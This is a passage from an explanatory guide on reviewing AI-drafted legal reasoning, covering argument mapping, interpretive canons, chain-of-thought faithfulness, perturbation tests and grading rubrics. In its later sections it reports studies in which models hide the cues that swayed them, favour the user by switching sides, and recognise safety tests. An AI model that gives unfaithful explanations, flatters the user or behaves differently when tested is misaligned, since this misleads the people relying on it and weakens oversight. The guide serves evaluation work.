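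A reviewer can raise the same objection to any argument that something is true "all the more so". Suppose an AI tool writes that the park must admit bicycles because it admits delivery vans, which are more dangerous. The reviewer looks for a reason to treat vans more leniently, such as the park café depending on deliveries. The draft then needs a reason why danger should still decide the question.

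### Opinions that lost the vote

Rabbinic courts decide by majority. In a Talmudic story, Rabbi Eliezer calls on a heavenly voice to prove that he is right about the purity of an oven, and the voice agrees. Rabbi Joshua replies that the Torah "is not in heaven", and the majority's ruling stands. As with the mujtahid and the layman, a ruling needs more than correctness to have authority.

Yet the Mishnah records the losing opinions and gives two reasons for doing so. One is that a later court may want to rely on the minority view. The other, from Rabbi Judah, is that someone may cite a teaching he has heard, and people need to be able to tell him that it is a particular rabbi's rejected view.

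Both explanations matter for text written by AI. If a draft gives only the majority view, the reader cannot consider whether the minority had the better argument for this case. A model may also present a rejected opinion as settled law, and a reviewer can recognise the mistake only if someone recorded whose opinion it was and that others rejected it. The reviewer should ask which views the draft left out, who held them and why they were rejected.

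Jewish scholars have disagreed about how fully a law book should give the sources and arguments for its rules. In the twelfth century Maimonides wrote a code of all Jewish law that mostly omits sources and dissenting views, so that readers could find the rule easily. Abraham ben David objected that earlier writers had given proofs and named their authorities. Without that information, he did not know why he should abandon his own tradition and evidence for Maimonides's book. A lawyer can make the same objection to a chatbot's confident answer that cites no sources.

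### A proposal named after the Mecelle

The Mecelle, the Ottoman civil code, raised a similar problem in Islamic law. A commission led by the statesman Ahmed Cevdet Pasha prepared it from Hanafi law between 1869 and 1876. Where Hanafi jurists had offered several rules, the commission chose one. This gave judges a text they could cite but left them less free to choose between opinions.

Kardeş, Göksu and Yaylalı (2026), in *Towards a New Grammar of Reasoning for Artificial Legal Intelligence*, want to impose a comparable order on legal AI with a system called Mecellem. It would connect legal rules, facts and documents in a network with defined types of relation, so that a reader could trace each conclusion to its sources. They cite Article 75 of the Mecelle, under which something established by proof counts as if people had seen it for themselves. All three work for NewMind AI, the company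 that develops Mecellem, and they describe their paper as work in progress.

They also apply the theory of qiyas to machine learning. They argue that a similarity an algorithm finds between two cases is only a correlation until someone defines and justifies the effective cause. The kombucha answer fails for this reason, since it treats a similarity to wine as the cause.

Their most concrete example is ArbiNext, an arbitration tool. The system must link each claim about evidence to a passage in a source document. A separate program then checks the document for that passage. If the program can't find the passage, the system marks the evidence as unverified and leaves it out of the reasoning.

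This would catch an invented quotation, and it might have caught the four declarations in the Mississippi order that were not in the record. But Kardeş and colleagues write that the mechanism "guarantees that the system works only with verifiable evidence". Finding a passage does not show that the passage is true, and it cannot replace the support check. The model that cited verse 4:11 for the mother's share would have passed, because the words it quoted are in the verse. Testing the guarantee would require error counts from real case files, preferably collected by someone with no stake in the product.

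A system could record the effective cause of each analogy in the same way, which would help a reviewer find it. The reviewer would still have to judge whether it was the right cause. Jurists can disagree about this even when they can see every source, as they did over the Ramadan fast. Kardeş and colleagues accept that a traceable output is not binding in itself, and that human oversight is real only if the overseer can evaluate and question the reasoning.

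## Mapping the arguments for and against a conclusion

To question an argument, a reviewer first has to find its parts, which may be scattered over several pages of a fluent memorandum. The reviewer can gather them into an argument map, a diagram or numbered list that sets out a claim, the premises that support it and the arguments against it. Researchers in AI and law have worked out rules for drawing these maps and for deciding which arguments withstand the objections to them. People can apply these rules by hand to a small dispute, such as whether a child may take a bicycle into the park.

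### From prose to premises

In *Dunnachie v Kingston-upon-Hull City Council* (2004), an unfairly dismissed employee wanted compensation for humiliation and distress. Under the Employment Rights Act 1996, tribunals had to consider the employee's "loss", and his employer argued that this meant only financial loss.

A reviewer who maps the employer's argument starts with the claim. *Interpretation, Argumentation, and the Determinacy of Law* (Sartor, 2023) gives such claims a standard form: an expression in a named document should (or should not) be interpreted as meaning, including or excluding something. The employer claimed that "loss" in the Act should be interpreted as meaning financial loss. The choice of verb matters because a statement in a draft that "loss" does not include emotional harm could mean that it never does or only that it sometimes doesn't.

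The reviewer then looks for the canon and the premise that lead to the claim. Walton, Sartor and Macagno (2016), in *An argumentation framework for contested cases of statutory interpretation*, use the same template for every canon. The employer's argument looks like this:

1. If reading a word in a certain way fits ordinary language, then presumably it should be read that way.
2. Reading "loss" as financial loss fits ordinary language.
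3. So "loss" should be read as financial loss.

Line 2 needs its own support, such as evidence of how English speakers use the word. A draft may assert it without support, which is easy to see on a map because nothing appears beneath line 2.

The general form of an interpretive argument is

$$\text{Fits}(C,E,D,M)\;\Rightarrow\;\text{Read}(E,D,M)$$

If reading the expression $E$ in document $D$ as $M$ fits the canon $C$, then presumably $E$ in $D$ should be read as $M$. In the rule's notation, a double arrow stands for "presumably" and marks the rule as defeasible, so a stronger reason can defeat the conclusion even when the premises are true. In an example Sartor borrows from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, Harry was born in Bermuda, so presumably he is a British citizen, but we should give up that conclusion if we learn that both his parents are citizens of another country.

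In *Dunnachie*, the House of Lords limited the award for unfair dismissal to financial loss. A lawyer could argue from the law's purpose for the opposite result, since compensation for distress would protect workers better and deter unfair dismissals. This argument and the argument for the limit can both have true premises, although their conclusions contradict each other.

### Eleven types of argument

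In 1991 the legal theorists Neil MacCormick and Robert Summers published a comparison of how courts in several countries interpret statutes. They identified eleven types of argument. The table shows a hypothetical example of each, using the park rule.

| Argument from | A term should be read | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary meaning | as a native speaker would understand it | People call anything that carries a person a vehicle. |
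| Technical meaning | in its technical sense, if the context is technical | Traffic engineers count bicycles as vehicles. |
| Contextual harmonisation | in line with the rest of the statute and related ones | Another by-law sets a speed limit for cyclists in the park. |
| Precedent | as courts have read it before | A court has held that a scooter is a vehicle under this rule. |
| Statutory analogy | as similar provisions elsewhere use it | The cemetery rules use "vehicle" for motor vehicles only. |
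| A legal concept | in line with a concept lawyers have already developed | Legal writers define a vehicle as something its owner must register. |
| General principles | in conformity with established legal principles | Courts read penalties narrowly when in doubt. |
| History | as people have come to understand it over time | Park keepers have admitted bicycles for eighty years. |
| Purpose | so as to serve the aim of the provision or statute | The rule protects people on foot. |
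| Substantive reasons | so as to serve a goal fundamental to the legal order | Children need safe places to play. |
| Intention | as the legislature intended | The council's minutes discuss only cars. |

MacCormick later grouped the types of argument into linguistic ones, which rely on ordinary or technical meaning, those about aims and values, which rely on purpose or substantive reasons, and those that rely on the legal system around the text, which include most of the rest. He kept intention separate because lawyers can use any of the other types as evidence of what a legislature intended.

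A reviewer can mark which of the eleven types of argument a draft uses, then check whether any of the others supports the opposite reading. The number of types a draft uses doesn't show how strong its reasoning is, since one good precedent may be enough.

Other lists divide the arguments differently. Giovanni Tarello found fourteen types in Italian law, including an argument against any reading that makes part of a statute redundant. *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (2025) used eight types to label the reasoning in court decisions, and only 3% of the arguments were historical. The annotators recorded only the reasoning that a court finally adopted. A reviewer also needs the arguments that are rejected in a draft or missing from it, because one of them may be stronger than the accepted argument.

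### Critical questions

Douglas Walton, a Canadian philosopher, catalogued common patterns of argument and paired each with critical questions about how it can fail. *TRACE* (2026), a proposal for auditing AI agents, counts about sixty of these patterns and compares the questions to a built-in cross-examination. For arguments about the meaning of a legal text, Walton and colleagues suggest three questions, to be asked in this order:

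- What other readings should the author consider?
- What reasons are there to reject them?
- What reasons are there to think that one of them is as good as the chosen reading, or better?

Opposing readings of a legal text can rely on the same canon of interpretation. In everyday speech, "vehicle" can mean anything that carries people or only something with a motor, so both sides of a dispute may argue from ordinary meaning. In *Interpretive Argumentation Schemes*, Walton, Macagno and Sartor (2014) give six questions to ask about an argument from ordinary meaning, three about other ordinary readings and three about other settings, such as a technical one. They warn that these questions do not cover every objection.

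Asking a question may not be enough to defeat an argument. If a draft relies on an expert and the reviewer asks whether the expert is biased, the author can fairly ask for proof. Walton and colleagues think that someone who challenges an interpretation must likewise offer an alternative. "Could 'vehicle' mean motor vehicle here, as it does in the cemetery rules?" is therefore a more useful comment than "Have you considered other meanings?", because it gives the author a specific alternative to answer.

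*Using Argumentation Schemes to Model Legal Reasoning* (2022) describes a three-stage pattern from HYPO, an early program for reasoning about legal cases. One side makes a claim, the other challenges it, and the first side tries to answer the challenge. A draft that goes from an objection to its conclusion without answering the objection is missing the third stage.

### How one argument defeats another

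Suppose the park guard argues that "vehicle" includes bicycles because that is its ordinary meaning. An opponent could produce a survey in which most people say a bicycle is not a vehicle. This undermines the argument by attacking one of its premises. An opponent could also argue that, given the rule's purpose, it should allow children's bicycles. This rebuts the guard's argument because the two conclusions are incompatible.

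An opponent could also undercut the argument by showing that the by-law has its own definition of "vehicle". People may well call bicycles vehicles, but their usage would no longer settle what the word means in the by-law. The guard could still win on another ground, for example if the definition lists bicycles.

Walton and colleagues map a British case about student grants that shows two of these attacks. Students qualified only if they had been "ordinarily resident" in the United Kingdom for three years. The Court of Appeal held that years spent there only for study did not count. It reasoned that the Education Act should be consistent with the Immigration Act, under which students had only conditional permission to stay. The House of Lords unanimously reversed the decision. It rebutted the argument by citing the ordinary meaning of the words and the lack of any sign that Parliament wanted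 a further restriction. It also attacked the premise that the Immigration Act could be used to interpret the Education Act. A reviewer with this map would know to ask whether the two statutes were related closely enough to interpret one in light of the other.

Formal argumentation, a field of logic and computer science, has rules for working out the combined effect of such attacks. Janeček and Sartor use a simple version, in which an argument is "out" if an argument that is "in" attacks it, and "in" otherwise. Any conclusion that depends on an "out" premise is also out. They also assume that an argument cannot attack a stronger one, so a weaker rebuttal has no effect.

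### The child's bicycle under two rankings

Janeček and Sartor apply these rules to the child in their park example, whom they call Tom. The guard argues as follows:

1. If reading "vehicle" as including bicycles fits ordinary language, then presumably "vehicle" includes bicycles.
2. That reading fits ordinary language, because people use the word for any means of transport that can carry a person.
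3. So "vehicle" includes bicycles.

A further step connects the meaning of the word to the case. If "vehicle" includes bicycles and Tom's device is a bicycle, then it is a vehicle, and the rule keeps it out. Tom's side argues from purpose:

1. If reading "vehicle" as excluding children's bicycles fits the purpose of the rule, then presumably "vehicle" excludes them.
2. That reading fits the purpose, because it helps families enjoy the park and does not significantly affect anyone else's peace or safety.
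3. So "vehicle" excludes children's bicycles.

The two conclusions can't both be true. Janeček and Sartor treat Tom's argument from purpose as stronger, so the guard's argument cannot attack it. Since nothing attacks Tom's argument, it is in. It attacks the guard's argument, so that argument is out, along with its conclusion that Tom's bicycle is a vehicle.

If the argument from ordinary language is stronger instead, Tom's argument cannot attack it. The guard's argument is then accepted and Tom's is rejected, so the bicycle must stay outside.

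| Stronger argument | Guard's argument | Tom's argument | Is the bicycle a vehicle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Out | In | No |
| Ordinary language | In | Out | Yes |
| Neither | In if Tom's is out | In if the guard's is out | Undetermined |

If neither argument is stronger, each attacks the other, and there are two consistent ways to label them, each accepting one argument and rejecting the other. Walton and colleagues call an argument "defensible" if it is accepted under at least one such labelling and "justified" if it is accepted under all of them, so here both arguments are defensible and neither is justified. Sartor concludes that the law does not determine the answer in some conflicts of this kind.

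The wording, canons and evidence are the same in every row, and only the ranking changes. The map shows the reviewer which choice is contested, but someone still has to make that choice and give reasons for it. A map of the chatbot's earlier answer about the park rule would have two arguments, one for a "safe" reading and one for a "most likely intent" reading, but no ranking, because the answer did not indicate which should prevail in law.

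Reasons for ranking one argument above another can go on the map as arguments of their own. Walton and colleagues mention a proposed rule that ordinary meaning takes priority over technical meaning in criminal law. They also describe how Italy's highest court for civil cases extended a word for "damage" to cover harm to health, because health's status as a constitutional value outweighed the traditional reading. But *Case Frames and Case-Based Arguments in Statutory Interpretation* (2024) treats such rankings as defaults, so there may be reasons to give more weight to a lower-ranked argument. A reviewer should therefore expect a draft to explain why purpose prevails over wording, or the reverse, under the rule in question, and not just cite a general ranking.

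The facts can change the result even when the ranking stays the same. Suppose the guard has records showing that children on bicycles often injure toddlers, which undermines the second line of Tom's argument. If Tom has no reply, his argument is out and the guard's is back in, even if purpose ranks above ordinary language. It makes sense to check the factual premises before the ranking.

The map also shows that if Tom defeats the claim that "vehicle" includes bicycles, the guard loses the only argument on the map for keeping out an adult's racing bike. The guard could avoid this by making the narrower claim that "vehicle" includes adults' bicycles, which Tom's argument doesn't contradict.

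### A tool that shows the structure of a judgment

Software can lay out a text's reasoning for the reader. In *JudgmentLens*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) present a tool that uses language models to help people without legal training read Chinese court judgments. Before designing it, they surveyed 34 people who had been involved in legal proceedings, and 22 reported difficulty with the court's reasoning.

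A user uploads a judgment and can switch between nine views. The Logic Graph connects the facts and evidence to the court's considerations, the disputed issues and the ruling. The Evidence view lists what each item was meant to prove, whether the court accepted it and why, and how it affected the result. In a theft case, for example, the graph shows that the court rejected a price appraisal because of procedural defects and used other evidence to work out the amount stolen. An icon beside each entry opens the judgment at the relevant paragraph and highlights the text.

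Chen and colleagues tested JudgmentLens with 16 people without legal training. Each read two 14-page theft judgments, one as a PDF and the other in JudgmentLens, and answered five questions about each judgment. The researchers varied the order and which judgment appeared in which format.

| Average result | PDF | JudgmentLens |
|---|---|---|
| Time in minutes | 14.69 | 10.44 |
| Workload (1 to 7) | 4.61 | 2.96 |
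| Self-rated understanding (1 to 7) | 3.95 | 5.45 |
| Score on the questions (out of 10) | 7.75 | 8.81 |

The differences in time, workload and self-rated understanding were statistically significant, but the difference in scores was not. Participants felt that they understood more, but the study had too few of them to establish whether they did.

The study also provides little evidence about argument maps in particular. Participants used the whole tool, and when they ranked its views, 11 put the Case Summary first and only one chose the Logic Graph. The researchers had checked the tool's output by hand and planted no errors, so the test did not measure whether the links help people catch a mistake.

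Participants later read a third judgment with the chatbot DeepSeek beside the PDF. Some did not know what to ask it because they could not yet tell which points mattered. For ease of verification, participants rated the plain PDF 5.50 out of 7, JudgmentLens 4.63 and the PDF with DeepSeek 3.63. These ratings are only suggestive, since participants always used the chatbot last and with a different case.

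### What a map costs and what it leaves out

Drawing a map by hand takes time and practice, and careful people may map the same arguments differently. In *Dunnachie*, the employer could rely on an earlier case, *Norton Tool*, that limited "loss" to financial loss. But in *Johnson v Unisys*, Lord Hoffmann had remarked that "loss" could include emotional harm, though the result did not depend on his remark. Walton and colleagues consider several ways to map this conflict, including treating *Johnson* as no precedent at all and treating it as a weak precedent that loses to a stronger one. The employer wins on both, but the two maps could give different results in a later case with no precedent against *Johnson*.

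The reviewer can save time by mapping only the steps that decide the case. Walton and colleagues imagine a dismissed worker who lost €100 and suffered no emotional harm. His loss is €100 whether or not "loss" includes distress, so nobody needs to choose between the two readings.

A language model can draw a map in seconds, but it may fill a gap in the argument with a premise that isn't in the draft. The map then looks complete, which hides the gap from the reviewer. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a generated representation can itself obscure the reasoning. One precaution is to mark every premise as quoted from the draft or added by whoever drew the map. Even an accurate map contains only the draft's own arguments, so the reviewer still has to look elsewhere for objections.

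Checking a model's suggestions may also take more effort than they are worth. Janeček and Sartor expect models to help most where there is a large scholarly debate in digital form, and note that a textbook or commentary may already give lawyers everything they need. Evidence from practising lawyers is scarce. Billi (2025), in *Legal Reasoning Through Factor-Based Reasoning and Argumentation in the Context of Explainability*, developed several methods for explaining legal decisions by AI but had no access to a varied group of lawyers and citizens who could test them.

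Some legal judgments are hard to divide into premises. Carneades, a program that Walton and colleagues use for their maps, lets people give each argument a weight between 0 and 1. But adding the weights makes sense only if the arguments are independent. Tom's argument from purpose and an argument that children need places to play both rely on the benefit to children, so adding their weights would count much of that benefit twice.

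The provision in *Dunnachie* required tribunals to award whatever they considered "just and equitable in all the circumstances". A map can record which reading of "loss" a tribunal adopted and which circumstances it took into account, but not why £5,000 would be fair and £8,000 too much. Breaking the decision into smaller premises would only make the figure look calculated.

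## Whether the stated reasons produced the answer

A reviewer can find that a draft cites only genuine sources, uses every canon properly and answers every objection, and still not know whether those reasons influenced the conclusion. Careful reading can't settle this question, known as faithfulness, because someone who already has a conclusion can usually find respectable reasons for it.

In *JPO* (2026), a paper on training models to predict criminal judgments, one model wrote explanations for a second model to learn from. The first model saw both the facts of each case and the court's judgment, and in early experiments it worked backward from the judgment. The facts and rules in an explanation written this way did not lead the model to the outcome, though the explanation may still be good law, since the court may well have been right.

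Whether the stated reasons produced the answer matters most when the reviewer wants to rely on the system again. If a hint in the question produced the answer, a different hint may later produce the opposite answer with equally good reasons.

### What visible reasoning leaves out

Many models write out steps before they answer. These steps, known as a chain of thought, look like a record of how the model reached its answer. To test whether they are, researchers add a cue to the prompt, such as a remark that a professor favours option B. If the model switches to B, they check whether its chain of thought mentions the professor.

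*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) summarises several studies of this kind. In one, models often relied on hidden cues and left them out of their explanations. In a later one, newer reasoning models seldom mentioned hints, even when these had clearly influenced their answers. Other researchers cut the chain of thought off partway and ask for the answer at once. If the answer doesn't change, the model probably didn't need the missing steps to reach it.

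*Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) tested seven models on four sets of legal questions. It kept the facts of each case fixed, replaced the named authority with an unrelated one, and checked whether the verdict changed. When the models had to name the governing authority, they named the right one in 67 to 100% of their answers. Replacing it changed the verdict much less consistently: 0 to 22% of the time on CaseHOLD, a test about the holdings of American cases, and 30 to 77% on cases from the European Court of Human Rights and the US Supreme Court.

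An unchanged verdict isn't always a fault, because the model may disregard the unrelated authority and use law it learned in training, much as a lawyer would ignore a misprinted citation. Even so, a reader who checks the citation learns only whether the law supports the verdict, not what led the model to it. The models in this study were fairly small, so the rates may not apply to the leading commercial models.

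Developers monitor chains of thought for signs of misconduct, such as cheating on a test. This can work even when the reasoning is incomplete, because one revealing sentence is enough to flag a problem. A legal reviewer would need to rely on the absence of such a sentence, which is much weaker evidence, because the user's hint may have affected the answer even if the chain of thought never mentions it.

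### Judges have hunches too

A lawyer might reply that judges also find their reasons after reaching a decision. In 1929 Joseph Hutcheson, a federal judge in Texas, wrote that he would study the materials, brood over the case and wait for a hunch about the right result before working out the reasons for his opinion.

Legal theorists use a distinction from the philosophy of science, between discovery and justification, to explain why it need not matter whether the stated reasons produced the answer. Discovery is the process by which someone reaches a conclusion, and justification is the argument that supports it. A chemist may think of a formula in a dream and still prove it in the laboratory. The American philosopher Richard Wasserstrom applied the distinction to judges in 1961. On this view, an appeal court should examine the published reasons and ignore how the judge reached the decision.

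American courts mostly do this. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Supreme Court disapproved of questioning a cabinet secretary about how he had reached a decision, and noted that nobody could question a judge that way.

Yet courts sometimes do consider what caused a decision. A well-reasoned judgment won't stand if the judge took a bribe. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected the government's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence suggested that officials had contrived it. Courts presume that stated reasons are honest until someone produces evidence that they aren't. The experiments with planted cues provide such evidence about language models in general, but not about any particular answer.

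### Which safeguards carry over to a model

A judge's published reasons also commit the court. If a court rules that a Sunday deadline moves to Monday, it has to apply that rule to the next party too, or explain why that party's case is different. This discourages judges from inventing a convenient reason. A model has no such commitment, and may give the opposite reason in its next answer unless someone gives it the first one. But if a judge signs a draft that a model wrote, the reasons in it commit the court.

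Judges are also accountable. Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse point out in *Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?* (2026) that a model does not hope for promotion, has no professional reputation to maintain and has little reason to fear losing its powers. After Wingate's clerk used an AI tool, Wingate had to answer a senator's letter and an appeals court gave the case to another judge, but nothing comparable could happen to the tool.

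Lawyers can question a judge to some extent at a hearing, and an appeal court can send a case back for better reasons. A user can question a model too, but its reply is also generated text and may be as unfaithful as its first explanation. However, a model can decide the same case again with no memory of its earlier attempts, which a judge cannot do.

The lawyer's reply therefore works when a judge checks the draft thoroughly and would defend its reasons independently. The reasons are then the judge's own, and it matters little how the model arrived at them. The reply is much weaker if the judge trusts the model on unchecked points, or if the model decides alone.

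### Whether doctrine constrains a model

Engel and colleagues argue that the duty to justify a decision in terms of legal doctrine (the settled concepts and tests of a field of law) is a safeguard for both judges and models. Legal realists, who doubt that doctrine determines what judges decide, would expect this duty to make little difference.

To test this, the researchers used 13 cases about freedom of assembly, which Article 11 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects. They gave seven models a short official summary of the facts in each case. The models had to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation, and write the reasons. The researchers varied the doctrinal material the models received.

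| Material added to the facts | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None | 73% |
| An outline of the court's four-step analysis | 75% |
| Passages retrieved from the court's guide to Article 11 | 80% |
| A network of linked legal questions and precedents | 87% |
| Both the passages and the network | 90% |
| Both, merged by GPT-5 into a plan for the analysis | 96% |

The increase is evidence that the doctrinal material affected the answers. But the outline alone, which set out the court's order of reasoning for the models to follow, made no significant difference. Most of the improvement came from giving the models more law. In the last version, GPT-5 had also picked out the decisive questions and relevant precedents, though its instructions were to leave the legal assessment to the model writing the judgment.

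Better reasoning was only a weak sign of a correct prediction, so a reviewer who judged these predictions by the quality of their reasons would often have been wrong. The researchers gave each text a quality score between 0 and 1, based largely on grades from other models. When the score was 0.1 higher, the prediction was 4.3 percentage points more likely to be correct. But in a randomly chosen pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, the correct answer would have the higher score only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

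With only 13 cases, each one accounts for almost eight percentage points. The training data for five of the seven models may also have included the court's decisions. The other two models still improved between the first and last versions, GPT-4o from 77 to 100% and DeepSeek-R1 from 64 to 85%. Tests on other areas of law would show whether the result is general.

### Looking inside the model

Researchers with access to a model can record the numbers it computes as it writes, which they cannot do with a judge's thoughts. *Cited but Not Consulted* used these numbers, called hidden states, to track which verdict a model was moving towards. A more ambitious experiment would alter the part of the computation that represents, for example, a defendant's nationality, to test whether the verdict changed.

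Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, suggests that progress in such methods may eventually let people verify the substance of government decisions in ways that are impossible with human administrators, though he treats this as more speculative than his proposals for current systems. Such verification would weaken the case for looking only at the justification. Courts avoid asking how a judge reached a decision partly because they have no reliable way to find out. If an inspection showed that nationality had determined a sentence, it would be hard to defend the sentence by citing its well-written reasons.

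Such an inspection requires the model's files, which the companies behind the leading commercial models do not publish. Even with the files, an inspector may find a pattern that appears whenever the model favours one party but does not cause it to do so.

Developers can also build a system in which part of the stated reasoning has to produce the answer. *Which Changes Matter?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents LexGuard, which uses language models to extract the facts of a criminal case and propose statutes. A logic program then checks whether the facts satisfy each statute's conditions. The stated conditions determine the result at that step, because the program uses nothing else. But language models still select the facts, and might select them to suit a conclusion.

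### Six changes to the question

A perturbation test changes one feature of the input and checks whether the answer changes as the law says it should. Chen and colleagues state the requirement formally. Let $x$ be the original case, $\tau(x)$ the altered case and $f$ the model. For a legally irrelevant change, the model should satisfy

$$f(\tau(x))=f(x)$$

and for a material change

$$f(\tau(x))=y_\tau$$

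where $y_\tau$ is the correct answer to the altered case. The tester should write down $y_\tau$ before running the test, since it is easy to find a justification for an unexpected answer afterwards. Each version also needs a new conversation. *LLMs on Trial* (2025), which tests models for judicial bias, uses a separate query for each version so that the model cannot compare them.

The tester first repeats the question word for word. The law gives one answer to one set of facts, so if the model's answer changes, chance played a part. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) tested three models on 500 American appeals on which the judges had disagreed. Each model was asked 20 times who should win each appeal, with settings meant to remove randomness. Claude 3.5 named different winners on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%.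 Those models date from 2024, and newer ones may be more consistent.

A few repetitions may not be enough. If a model favours one party with probability $p$ and the runs are independent, the chance that $n$ runs all agree is

$$p^n+(1-p)^n$$

With $p=0.9$, five runs all agree about 59% of the time, so a tester could easily conclude that the model is stable. Twenty runs all agree only about 12% of the time.

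The next step is to reword the question without changing its meaning. If the answer changes, the phrasing is influencing it. Answers to questions about ordinary meaning are especially sensitive to phrasing. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) reports that rewording produced both answers in nearly every combination of model and question.

The tester then changes a legally irrelevant fact, such as a party's gender, or adds scenic description. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) describes an experiment that surrounded legal questions with scenic descriptions containing no numbers or legal terms. The descriptions still affected the results, sometimes in opposite directions for models from the same company. A model whose answer changes with the scenery is easily distracted, and one whose answer changes with a party's gender may be discriminating. The tester has to make sure that the fact is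 legally irrelevant, because in some countries a defendant's wealth, for instance, can properly affect the size of a fine.

Changing a decisive fact should change the outcome. The lawyers who worked on *JPO* edited one such fact, for example the amount of drugs or the severity of an injury, in each of 500 criminal cases. A model that keeps its old answer has not taken the fact into account, even if its explanation discusses it at length. The model may be responding to the overall appearance of the case.

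The tester asks the model to answer again, assuming that the rule the draft relies on no longer exists. Deleting the rule from the question isn't enough, because the model may know it from training. If the conclusion stays the same and no other rule supports it, the cited rule probably did not produce the original answer. Like Wambaugh's test for precedents, this test fails when a conclusion has two independent grounds.

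Finally, the tester asks the same question as the opposing side. A model may properly write different briefs for the two sides, but it should give both the same answer about who ought to win. If it tells each side that they should win, it is favouring the user.

### A filing on Monday

Suppose a court's Rule 6 gives parties 14 days to file, and Rule 7 moves a deadline to the next working day if the court is closed. The last day is a Sunday, a charity files on Monday, and a model answers that the filing is timely because of Rule 7. A tester might get these hypothetical results:

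| Change | Correct answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| None, asked 20 times | Timely | Timely every time |
| "Did the charity miss the deadline?" | Timely | Timely |
| A tobacco company files instead | Timely | Timely |
| The charity files on Tuesday | Late | Late |
| The court has repealed Rule 7 | Late | Timely |
| The other side's lawyer asks | Timely | Timely |

The model seems to go wrong only when the tester removes Rule 7. The tester should read that answer to find out why. If the answer cites a real statute that also extends Sunday deadlines, the tester overlooked a second ground and the model was right. If it just asserts that Sunday deadlines move to Monday, the model has probably relied on a pattern found in many legal systems and would give the same answer with or without Rule 7.

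The original answer is still correct, so a reviewer who needs only that answer can use it after reading Rule 7. But the reviewer now has good reason not to trust the model about a court with unusual deadlines.

If the 20 runs had split 14 to 6, the results would be harder to interpret, because any later change might be due to chance. The tester would then have to run every version many times and compare the proportions.

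### When the better advocate wins

Reversing the sides is especially important if a model acts as a judge or advises one. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) used simulated contests to test how much the advocates' skill affects the result. The contests were based on 15 appeals on which the judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models wrote 1,200 arguments as advocates. Twenty model set-ups then acted as judges, each reading the facts, the main legal question and one argument for each side.

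The researchers assigned advocates to sides at random, so each advocate should have won about half its contests if its skill made no difference. For two advocates that won $m_1$ and $m_2$ of their $n$ contests against each other, they measured persuadability as

$$p_2=\frac{|m_1-m_2|}{2n}$$

If one advocate wins 75% of the contests, $p_2$ is 0.25. The strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63% and just over 90% of the time, depending on the judge. With the leading commercial models as judges, the range was about 66 to 79%.

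Some of this influence is proper, because a good argument should sometimes decide a close case. To test whether the content of the arguments mattered, the researchers had an advocate model argue against itself and gave only one side a summary of the arguments from the real case. That side won more often in all eight match-ups, but usually by a small margin.

Two law graduates also compared 180 pairs of arguments and agreed on only 100, which is little better than chance. Both ranked GPT-5.1 as the best advocate, as the AI judges did. But neither ranked GPT-4o last, although the AI judges consistently found it the least persuasive. The AI judges may therefore have responded to features of the arguments that the graduates did not value.

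An AI judge that is hard to persuade may not be using its own judgment. GPT-5 nano, on its lowest reasoning setting, was the least persuadable judge on average, but it picked a different winner in 58% of the contests when Suttle and Lillis reversed the order of the parties and their arguments. The leading commercial models did so in 11 to 18%. The order in which a judge reads two written arguments has no legal significance, so each of these changes is a failed perturbation test.

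A separate problem was that Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured the user. It first decided cases without being given any arguments. It switched sides in 11% of trials when the researchers presented the same case again with an argument for the other side, but in 55% when they sent a similar argument as a user's reply to its first decision. GPT-5.1 did not show this pattern. The researchers also found that models occasionally named a winner who did not match the reasoning they had just written. A reviewer can catch this failure of faithfulness by reading to the last line.

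### What passing the tests does not prove

A model can pass every test and still be wrong about the law. If the tester wrongly believes that Rule 7 covers Saturdays, and the model applies the rule that way, the model's answers will match all the predictions. The tests compare the model's answers with the tester's understanding of the law, so someone still has to check that understanding against the sources.

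Passing these tests also doesn't show that the model followed the steps it wrote down. The results show which changes to the input affected the answer, but several different computations could produce the same pattern. The model may also be sensitive to an irrelevant fact that nobody thought to change. The results apply only to the version tested, and a developer can update the model afterward.

Models may behave differently when they detect a test. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which AI systems recognised that they were undergoing safety tests. A model may also easily recognise a test made up of twenty copies of a question, each with one word changed, so a tester should use realistic documents and mix the altered cases with ordinary work.

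On hard questions, the tester may not know which answer the law supports. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme had a legal expert read pairs of answers in which the same model had named opposite winners. The expert found no unsound legal analysis in any of the answers, because the model had weighed the arguments differently each time. A model that always names the same winner would pass the repetition test on such a question, but its consistency would not make that party's case stronger.

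## Scoring reasoning with rubrics and measuring agreement

When competent lawyers could defend either answer to a legal question, researchers comparing AI systems have to score the reasoning itself, usually with help from legal experts. The experts often disagree, so researchers also have to find out how much to trust the scores.

### From one grade to a list of criteria

Law schools have long given whole answers a single grade. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of research on grading legal answers, describes a 1968 experiment in which 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. A single professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58, while the average of all 17 reached 0.96, where 1 means perfect consistency. In a German experiment, 15 or 16 markers graded each of 15 mock exam scripts. The highest and lowest grades for the same script differed by an average of 6.47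 points on an 18-point scale.

A rubric, a written list of scoring criteria, can narrow these differences. In another German study, markers' grades for a script spanned 5.25 points without a point scheme and 2.94 points with one.

Some rubrics apply to any question. In *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025), five certified Indian advocates graded exam scripts under headings such as authority, counter-arguments and language, without knowing which scripts AI had written. Scorers using such headings know to look for counter-arguments, but the headings don't show them which ones matter in the case. According to Nagl, a rubric written for the specific task does the most to bring the scores of model graders (language models that score other models' output) closer to those of human graders, although it does not help every model.

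To write one, an expert solves the problem, divides the solution into steps and decides what an answer must contain at each step. A rubric for a memorandum on the child's bicycle might ask whether the memorandum:

1. checks if the by-law defines "vehicle";
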